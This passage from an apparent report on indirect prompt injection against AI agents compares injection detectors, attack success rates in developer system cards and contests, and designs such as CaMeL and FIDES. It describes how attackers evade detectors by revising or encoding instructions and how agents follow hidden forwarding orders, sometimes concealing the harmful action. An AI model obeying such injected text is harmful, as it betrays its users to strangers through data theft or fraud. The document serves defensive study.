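| Spotlighting | – | – | 53% | – | – |
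| All together | 99.8% | – | 17% | – | 10% |

The detection rates cover only emails that led to a tool call, and the ranges span different versions of a detector. The share of teams covers the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini. The number of attempts counts only teams that succeeded, and it varied widely among them. The real emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron.

The LLM judge detected 99.4% of attacks, yet about a third of the teams that tried to beat it did so. The detection rate is an average over all attempts, but a team needed only one success. If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of getting through, a team would need about 167 attempts on average to succeed. The teams' attempts weren't independent, however, because they could learn from each failure.

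Most criminals would get less feedback from a stranger's mailbox, but they could practise on their own account, as Zenity did with Comet. Revising attacks has also worked against other detectors. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, PromptArmor's detection rate on one set of attacks fell from 70% to 36% after revision.

Defenders can revise their methods too. For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors and blocked close variants of earlier attacks, among other changes. Nobody then got past all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made these changes together, the contest doesn't show which helped most. It does suggest that combining detectors works better when they examine different evidence, which fits the earlier calculation about stacked controls.

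A detector also needs new training data as attacks change. Hashmi and colleagues trained a text classifier on the first phase to predict which emails would cause a tool call. Its F1 was 0.53 on other emails from a random split of the data, but only 0.08 on the second phase. Developers who test on a random split may therefore greatly overestimate how well a detector will work on later attacks.

Hashmi and colleagues found that their classifier predicted the later steps much better. When the assistant had called the tool, the classifier predicted whether the address was right with an F1 of 0.94, even in the second phase. They conclude that defenders should check the arguments of tool calls. I agree with the advice, but this result is weak evidence for it. About 84% of the tool calls in the first phase had the right address, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.91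 there. The classifier's AUROC on this prediction in the second phase was only 0.63.

Checking a tool call's arguments is better justified, because an attacker can reword an email indefinitely but still has to send the stolen data somewhere. Some systems go further and block a tool call based on what caused it or where its arguments came from, so they don't need to recognise the email as an attack.

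### Ten attacks in a million emails

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million emails, ten of which contain an attack. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean emails. It will catch about ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alert is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

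or about 0.1%. Someone reviewing the alerts would have to read roughly a thousand emails to find one attack. If the detector deleted the emails automatically, the company would lose 10,000 legitimate messages.

Catching every attack would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. The company would need to reduce false alarms to about one in 100,000 clean emails for even half its alerts to be real. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks in email, and it will be higher for some companies than others, but the assumed rate of ten per million emails is close to the eight per million web pages that Khodayari and colleagues found with explicit injections.

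By this standard, the contest's combined defences were far too sensitive for everyday use. A false-alarm rate of 10% would mean 100,000 false alarms in a million emails. The text classifier raised no false alarms on the 1,000 Enron emails, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 in a million.

False alarms also accumulate within a single task. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' web tests, a combination of text detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of comments and similar passages. The average page had 6.7 such passages. If the errors were independent, the detectors would flag about 15.5% of clean pages ($1 - 0.975^{6.7} \approx 0.155$, allowing for rounding).

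A company can reduce false alarms by running a second check on the emails that the first one flags. If the second check also flagged 1% of clean emails, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100. Another option is to check proposed tool calls instead of emails. An agent probably reads many more emails than it forwards, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm, and a user can more easily confirm an unusual payment than review thousands of messages.

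### How injection classifiers perform

Because of the base-rate problem, a classifier's detection rate is useful only alongside its false-alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors on both rates. Liu collected clean tool results by running the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Liu then planted known attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that changed as injected. Liu also tested the detectors on injections from BIPIA.

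The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The first column of figures uses each detector's normal setting. The other three columns show the share of attacks caught when Liu adjusted the detector to flag 1% of clean text in that test.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
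| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose its detector by the BIPIA results would have picked PIGuard, which was almost useless on AgentDojo. At its normal setting, PIGuard also gave the highest possible injection score to a message confirming a password update. With no attacker present, an agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged a result would have failed 60% of AgentDojo tasks.

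Liu attributes these differences to training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, though not on the particular attacks in Liu's test. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the results containing those 53 instructions and 56% of the results containing the other nine, so training on the instructions evidently didn't help it detect them in new surrounding text. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the training sources available for checking, but Horizon-Labs had been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results.

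Prompt Guard 2's detection rate varied widely between tests. It caught 69% of Liu's AgentDojo attacks, but at its normal setting it caught 37% of the injections in Shire and Kim's main test and 9% of the malicious text in Liu, Wang and colleagues' web tests.

Detectors also have trouble with harmless text about security. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of about 0.99 on ordinary test data, yet it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts that mentioned security, instructions or similar subjects. They chose difficult prompts from public collections, so 31% isn't an estimate of the false alarm rate in a normal mailbox. It might be closer to the rate for a security team whose members email each other about prompt injection.

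Shire and Kim trained three detectors and found no threshold for any of them that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of these prompts. Their best detector gave most of the prompts it flagged a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, so most of those weren't borderline cases.

Training a detector on harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for attacks reduces false alarms, but perhaps only on similar prompts. Hashmi and colleagues' text classifier at first flagged 65% of NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. After they added some of the collection to its training data, it flagged 0.6% of the rest. Shire and Kim tried the same approach with harmless prompts written for the purpose. False alarms nearly disappeared on other prompts of that kind, but remained common on harmless prompts from public collections. They didn't test whether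 training on prompts from those collections would have fixed this.

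## How often do current agents follow injected instructions?

An injection that gets past every detector does no harm unless the model follows it. How often models follow injections depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports several tests of one product, in which the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.07% to 57%. The tests differed in the agent's task and the attacker's skill, and in some an older model often answered in Fable 5.1's place.

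### How developers train models to resist

One approach is to teach the model an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the sources that may give it instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, put the developer's system prompt at the top, the user's message below it and tool results at the bottom. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which these sources conflicted. If a web page in an example contained an instruction, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without that instruction. In the notation of He and colleagues, the aim is

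$$\pi(\cdot \mid H') \approx \pi(\cdot \mid H)$$

where $H$ is the clean context and $H'$ is the same context after an attacker has added an instruction. The trained model also resisted some types of attack that its training data did not contain.

But the model has to infer each source's rank from the text, and an attacker can imitate a higher-ranked source. Zenity did this to Comet with false reminders in the format of the browser's own prompt. The hierarchy also doesn't specify which instructions in a document the user wants the model to follow. Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by training the model to ignore all instructions in tool results, but a model that did this perfectly could not work through a to-do list in a file.

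Developers also train models on examples of real attacks. Google's Gemini team uses automated red teaming, in which software continually attacks Gemini to find injections that work. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how the company hardened Gemini 2.5 this way. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the team as saying that red teaming helped significantly increase the model's protection during tool use.

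A model learns from examples what injections tend to look like, including those written to look like routine office work. But no set of examples contains every wording, and the model may learn superficial features of the examples, as the detector PIGuard seems to have done in Liu's tests.

Reinforcement learning can keep generating new attacks during training. One model plays the attacker and earns a reward when the agent carries out the injected task. The agent earns a reward when it finishes the user's task and ignores the injected one. Without a reward for the user's task, the agent could score perfectly by doing nothing. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

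Ideally, a developer would choose the model's parameters $\theta$ so that even the best possible injection $x$ rarely worked:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{x} \Pr(\text{agent completes } T_m \mid x, \theta)$$

The developer would have to check every possible $x$ to guarantee a low value, but a simulated attacker tries only the texts it generates. If plain English already earns the attacker rewards, it may never try tag characters or Hebrew, and the agent then gets no practice resisting them.

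Resistance can also get worse from one model to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that researchers found Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The researchers objected that Anthropic had reported the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that developers should not expect a one-time fix.

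### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as success. In *WASP* (2025), Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested web agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing code. The attacker could post only what an ordinary user could, such as a comment. The agents started to follow the injected instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but completed the attacker's task in only 0% to 17%.

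The agents often accepted the attacker's task and then failed at it, as they often failed at their users' tasks. The researchers call this "security by incompetence". A more capable agent that was equally easy to mislead would complete more of the attacker's tasks, so a low completion rate from 2025 is poor evidence that a later agent is safe.

Which measure matters more depends on the attack. In ShadowLeak, opening a single web address sent the data to the attacker, so the agent had little left to get wrong once it had built the address. The Reddit attack on Comet took four steps across three websites, and a less capable agent might have failed at any of them. An unfinished attack can still do damage, for example if the agent deletes the user's files but fails to send the attacker a copy.

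*InjecAgent* (2024), by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, was one of the first large tests of prompt injection against agents, with 1,054 cases using simulated tools. An agent running on GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in 24% of cases, and adding a fixed sentence that stressed the instruction's importance nearly doubled that rate. These scores are now only of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models and trained their successors on this kind of attack.

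### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An attacker whose injections each have a 1% chance of success has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100 ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$) and more than a 99% chance in 500. An agent that resists 99% of injections may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

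The attempts usually aren't independent, however. A 1% average could mean that every scenario has a 1% chance of failure on each attempt. It could also mean that one scenario in a hundred fails every time and the others never do, in which case making 100 attempts at each scenario still breaks only 1% of them. If $p_s$ is the success rate in scenario $s$, and there are $S$ scenarios, the average chance of at least one success is

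$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \left[1 - (1 - p_s)^n\right]$$

This is never higher than the result from putting the average rate into the simpler formula, and it can be much lower.

VentureBeat reports that a single injection against Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% after 24 tries. The reported figure was 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so a few scenarios probably resisted every attempt.

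The independent formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure may start with a 1% chance of success and end with a much higher one, as the successful teams in LLMail-Inject seem to have done. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker sends one email to a thousand users of the same assistant, because the model and the injected text are the same each time.

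Real attackers may not get hundreds of attempts against one person. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection and that attackers usually don't know the details of the target system. But attackers can practise on their own accounts first, as Zenity did with Comet.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

A fixed test, which uses the same injections for every model, is easy to repeat, but its attacks may be out of date, and developers can train their models to resist similar ones. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in Google's tests, baseline defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks that did not adapt to them. Defences that do well in such a test may still fail against an attacker who has studied them.

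In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024, to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that agent, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is no longer a current model, but both results come from it, so the increase was entirely due to better attacks.

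Published defences are also vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to twelve defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic's September results contain an even larger jump. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns to write injections. Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade against coding agents, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The stronger version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and had no safeguards specific to injection.

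| Model | Earlier version of Shade | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looks safer than either Fable model if judged by the first column alone, but it has the worst result of the four models in the second.

These stress tests do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the tests, an advantage that few criminals would have. But it trained the earlier version against older Claude models and did not adjust it for the new ones, so an attacker who practised on the current model might do better than that version.

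### How Claude Fable 5.1 did in different tests

Anthropic reports more detail than most developers, including the number of attempts and the effect of safeguards outside the model. One safeguard is a set of *probes*, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, and it calls this combination auto mode.

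The percentages below are shares of individual attempts, except where the table gives a total number of tries. The figures in brackets show how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios, fixed attacks | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1% after 1 try, 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | – |
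| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 2.1% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browser, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.6% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Coding looks far more dangerous than computer use, but the tests used different scenarios and differently trained attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, computer use was more vulnerable, with a 4.1% attack success rate after 15 tries, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

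Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for requests involving cyberattacks or biology, and when one blocks a request, an older model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 received about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks occurred in its responses. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the attacker. If all requests count equally, Opus 4.8 must have followed nearly nine in ten of the injections it received ($0.569 / 0.64 \approx 0.89$).

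A safeguard against a different danger therefore increased exposure to prompt injection. Someone using Fable 5.1 for coding may unknowingly be relying on an older model's resistance to injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

The 2,826 clean results are encouraging, but they don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The classifiers determined which requests it answered, and they may have diverted the most effective attacks. The benchmark's fixed attacks give a fairer comparison in one respect, because they rarely succeeded against either model (one of 1,653 runs with a fallback model and four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1).

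In the browser test, auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3%. The test also used attacks that red-teamers had developed against an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

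The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was more optimistic about an earlier test, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In the September test, Opus 5 again had no failures in auto mode, but attacks succeeded in 2.1% of attempts without safeguards, so the zero was largely due to the safeguards.

The newest or largest model isn't always the most resistant. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, about a ninth of the rate for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, says the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. But it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Resisting injection and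 refusing to help a malicious user are separate abilities, as the difference between injections and jailbreaks suggests.

### Other developers' models

In OpenAI's August 2026 results, reported by TechRepublic, instructions injected through material such as emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

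Sol's measured vulnerability to strangers was about 75 times its vulnerability to its own users, but the ratio partly reflects the tests, because the attacks and tasks differed. The direct attacks resemble the conflicts that an instruction hierarchy covers most clearly, since the user openly contradicts the developer, while an instruction in an email may not openly contradict anything. TechRepublic notes that the rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

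The Gray Swan benchmark allows a more direct comparison between companies. Gray Swan ran the tests itself and built the benchmark with help from AI companies and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. An attacker given 15 tries had a 9.2% chance of success against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic. For most of the other companies' models, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

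Even in this comparison, the models may have had different levels of protection. The Claude models ran without injection safeguards but with their standard classifiers. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked while the benchmark was being developed, because many of the attacks would have suited those models especially well.

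Results can also change between editions of the same benchmark. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The rate is 4.8% in Anthropic's September results, but that edition added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5 became easier to attack.

All these models now have successors, so the figures describe the previous generation. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. A single update can make a large difference, as when the figure fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on the same edition of the benchmark.

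### What public contests found

Public contests draw attacks from many people, so the attacks are less predictable than a developer's own tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 22 agents and 44 scenarios. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (a little over 3%) succeeded. Most agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. The contest included attacks by the agent's own user, so its overall success rate is not a measure of indirect injection.

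*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later contest that focused on indirect injection. Of 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and contestants found at least one working attack against every model.

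These overall rates mix expert attacks with beginners' guesses and early experiments. A contest's best attacks better show what a determined criminal could do, so Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 contest attacks that worked well against several models. Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate is therefore stronger evidence of resistance than a similar rate against random injections from the web, such as those in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, many of which asked only for nonsense.

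### Hidden and encoded instructions

Few of these tests show how well a model resists a composite attack. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP rely mainly on instructions in readable text. Anthropic's standard example of an injection is an email with hidden text, and its browser test includes attacks in screenshots. But Anthropic doesn't say whether any attack in its tests was encoded, or give separate success rates for hidden instructions.

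Contestants may have used encodings, as many did in LLMail-Inject, but Gray Swan probably filtered out some encoded attacks. It selected attacks that worked on several models, and models differ in which encodings they can read. Graves's Reverse CAPTCHA tested encoded instructions directly, but it used trivia questions and models that are now old.

The ordinary rates are still a reasonable guide for text that is only hidden from people, because the model receives the same words. Encoding changes what the model receives. This could lower the rates if the model fails to decode the instruction, or raise them if the model decodes it but its training against injections did not cover instructions in that form.

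The rates above also leave out the filter that encoding is often meant to get past. For an encoded email, the chance that the agent follows the instruction is roughly

$$P(\text{passes the filter}) \times P(\text{model decodes it} \mid \text{passes}) \times P(\text{model follows it} \mid \text{decodes})$$

Suppose a filter lets through 5% of plain injections and the model follows 1% of those it receives, so an attacker succeeds 0.05% of the time. Suppose the filter also lets through 60% of encoded injections, and the model decodes half of those and follows 1% of the ones it decodes. The attacker then succeeds 0.3% of the time, six times as often, even though the model is half as likely to follow each injection it receives. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test of the model alone could make encoding look like a mistake by the attacker. Anthropic's tests with probes switched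 on come closer to measuring the filter and model together, and would be more useful still if they included the same injections in plain and encoded form.

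## What can the system around the model prevent?

Filters and training both fail sometimes, so a developer can plan for cases where an attacker controls which tool calls the model writes. The software that runs those calls can still block them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three properties that together let a stranger steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A mail assistant has the first two as soon as it opens an inbox, because anyone can send mail there. A forwarding tool adds the third, as does a feature that loads images or opens web addresses, as in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

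Removing any one of the trifecta's three parts prevents the theft. Willison has collected dozens of these flaws and finds that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But users can also create the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different vendors, and then no single vendor can fix the problem.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

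- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. An assistant that reads all incoming mail and can forward it has all three. Meta describes three ways to make such an assistant comply with the rule, and each would have affected the October 2026 invoice fraud differently.

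| Property removed | The mail assistant after the change | What the user loses | Effect on the hidden forwarding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers and suppliers | The agent never reads it, provided the sender check isn't fooled by a false display name |
| Sensitive access | Works in a test environment without real data | Most of the point of a mail assistant | The agent has no real mailbox to forward from |
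| Free outgoing action | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | Speed, and some independence | Blocked only if the company's own addresses don't count as trusted, or if the person notices |

The invoice fraud also shows why Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. Forwarding the attacker's invoice to accounts payable would have helped the fraud without leaking anything, so a developer guarding only against data theft might have let the agent forward mail freely inside the company.

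An agent can also move between configurations. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta doesn't consider the rule sufficient by itself and explicitly excludes lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer, from the rule's scope.

Many useful tasks need all three properties, so researchers have looked for designs that keep them but restrict how they interact. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, highlights a paper whose patterns prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks as a deliberate trade-off.

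### Marking untrusted text

The simplest design leaves the agent as it is and changes how untrusted text looks to the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions at Microsoft. *Delimiting* puts markers before and after the text. *Datamarking* replaces every space with a special character, so the marking runs throughout the text. *Encoding* converts the whole text to Base64 or a similar form. For all three, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

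The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, and datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% for summarising. Encoding the documents in Base64 reduced it to zero for summarising and 1.8% for answering questions. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo did its ordinary work much worse with encoding because it often misread the Base64, while GPT-4 handled the encoded text well.

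These results haven't held up against better attacks and newer models. He and colleagues ran four standard attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average success rate was 16.9% with no defence and 18.3% with spotlighting. On Llama 3.3, spotlighting lowered the rate only from 15.5% to 14.1%. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 resisted 2.7% of attacks both with and without delimiters.

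Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a reason. It describes a version of spotlighting that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. This worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical injection phrases, so the model may have been failing to recognise the instruction more than learning to distrust the email. Spotlighting is easy to implement and adds little overhead, but the model still decides whether to follow an injected instruction.

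### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which takes part of that decision away from the model. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

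CaMeL uses two models. A *planner* reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which sets out the tool calls and their order. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a summary. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, explains that an injection can therefore change a variable's value but cannot send instructions back to the planner.

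Separating the two models stops an attacker from choosing which tools run, but a call to the right tool could still contain an address the attacker supplied. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, therefore records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

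Microsoft's FIDES works in a similar way, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out its rules formally. Every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the combination of their labels, written with the symbol $\sqcup$, and a single untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted:

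$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

Data also has a list of people allowed to read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES uses the labels to enforce two kinds of rule:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it came from trusted data.
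- Data $d$ may go to a set of recipients $R$ only if every one of them is allowed to read it, or $R \subseteq \text{readers}(d)$.

Developers can combine or relax these rules for each tool. FIDES is also more flexible than CaMeL in that its planner may open a variable and read the untrusted text inside. From then on, the planner's context counts as untrusted, and the rules restrict what it can do.

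### A hidden forwarding order, step by step

Suppose a financial controller asks an assistant running on FIDES to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to a colleague, Dana, on Slack. This is essentially one of Costa and colleagues' worked examples. Suppose the inbox also contains the October invoice, in which an order to forward the email is written in invisible tag characters.

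1. The planner's context contains only the controller's request, so its label is $\mathbf{T}$. The planner calls the mail tool.
2. The tool returns three emails, and the software labels their text $\mathbf{U}$. It stores the text in a variable and tells the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model may well decode the hidden order and try to obey it, but all it can do is return text. The software stores that text in a second variable, also labelled $\mathbf{U}$.
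4. The planner calls the Slack tool with Dana as the recipient and the second variable as the message. The choice of tool and recipient came from trusted data, and the rule for this tool allows untrusted text in the message itself, so the software sends it.

The planner never read the order, so nothing prompted it to forward anything. If it had opened the first variable instead, it might have decoded the order and called the forwarding tool. But opening the variable would have changed the label of its context to $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$, so the software would have blocked the call.

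FIDES labels the text $\mathbf{U}$ because it came from an email, whether the attacker wrote the order in plain English, Base64 or Hebrew. Whatever a model decodes or translates from that text is also $\mathbf{U}$. Rewording the order might change the result of an injection classifier, which bases its answer on the words, but it doesn't change the label.

The protection depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. That was a sensible way to get a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it trusted all mail that appeared to come from its own staff, a convincing forgery could be labelled as trusted. FIDES also treats the user's message as trusted, so it would have given that label to the SearchLeak prompt, which arrived in a link as though the user had typed it.

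### What the guarantee costs

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, because the planner sometimes opened an untrusted variable and then continued as normal.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner that has to obey the same kind of rules. But FIDES completes far fewer than an unprotected agent: averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks, FIDES 50%, and the basic planner with rules 42%. Many of FIDES's failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to prevent.

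CaMeL stopped every attack in He and colleagues' tests, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed 35 of 92 ordinary tasks, compared with 53 for an unprotected agent. It also took an average of 165 seconds per task instead of 11.

An agent regains some of the lost usefulness if it can ask the user when a rule blocks it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that allowing this makes the comparison with unprotected agents fairer, because many of those already ask before every consequential action. With o3-mini, one such agent needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of the tasks.

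The paper's own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner the rules, so that it can choose actions that don't break them. It completed 59% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asks. On WASP's web tasks, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, but those tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

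### What an attacker can still do

In the Slack example, the hidden order could still have changed the summary. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. It could also make the model describe a false invoice as urgent and already approved, similar to the false priority task that Barracuda found in October. FIDES would deliver that summary to Dana, correctly labelled as untrusted, and Dana might act on it.

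An attacker can also supply a wrong value for an action the user wants. If the controller asks the agent to put any meeting requests in the calendar, the time and the participants have to come from the email. A stricter rule could allow only trusted values, but then the agent couldn't add the meetings.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the email to decide what to do. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so that the attacker controls only one bit. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but it may be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose the controller has told the agent to forward genuine invoices to accounts payable. If the attacker gets the quarantined model to answer "yes" for a false invoice, the agent will forward it to accounts payable as instructed.

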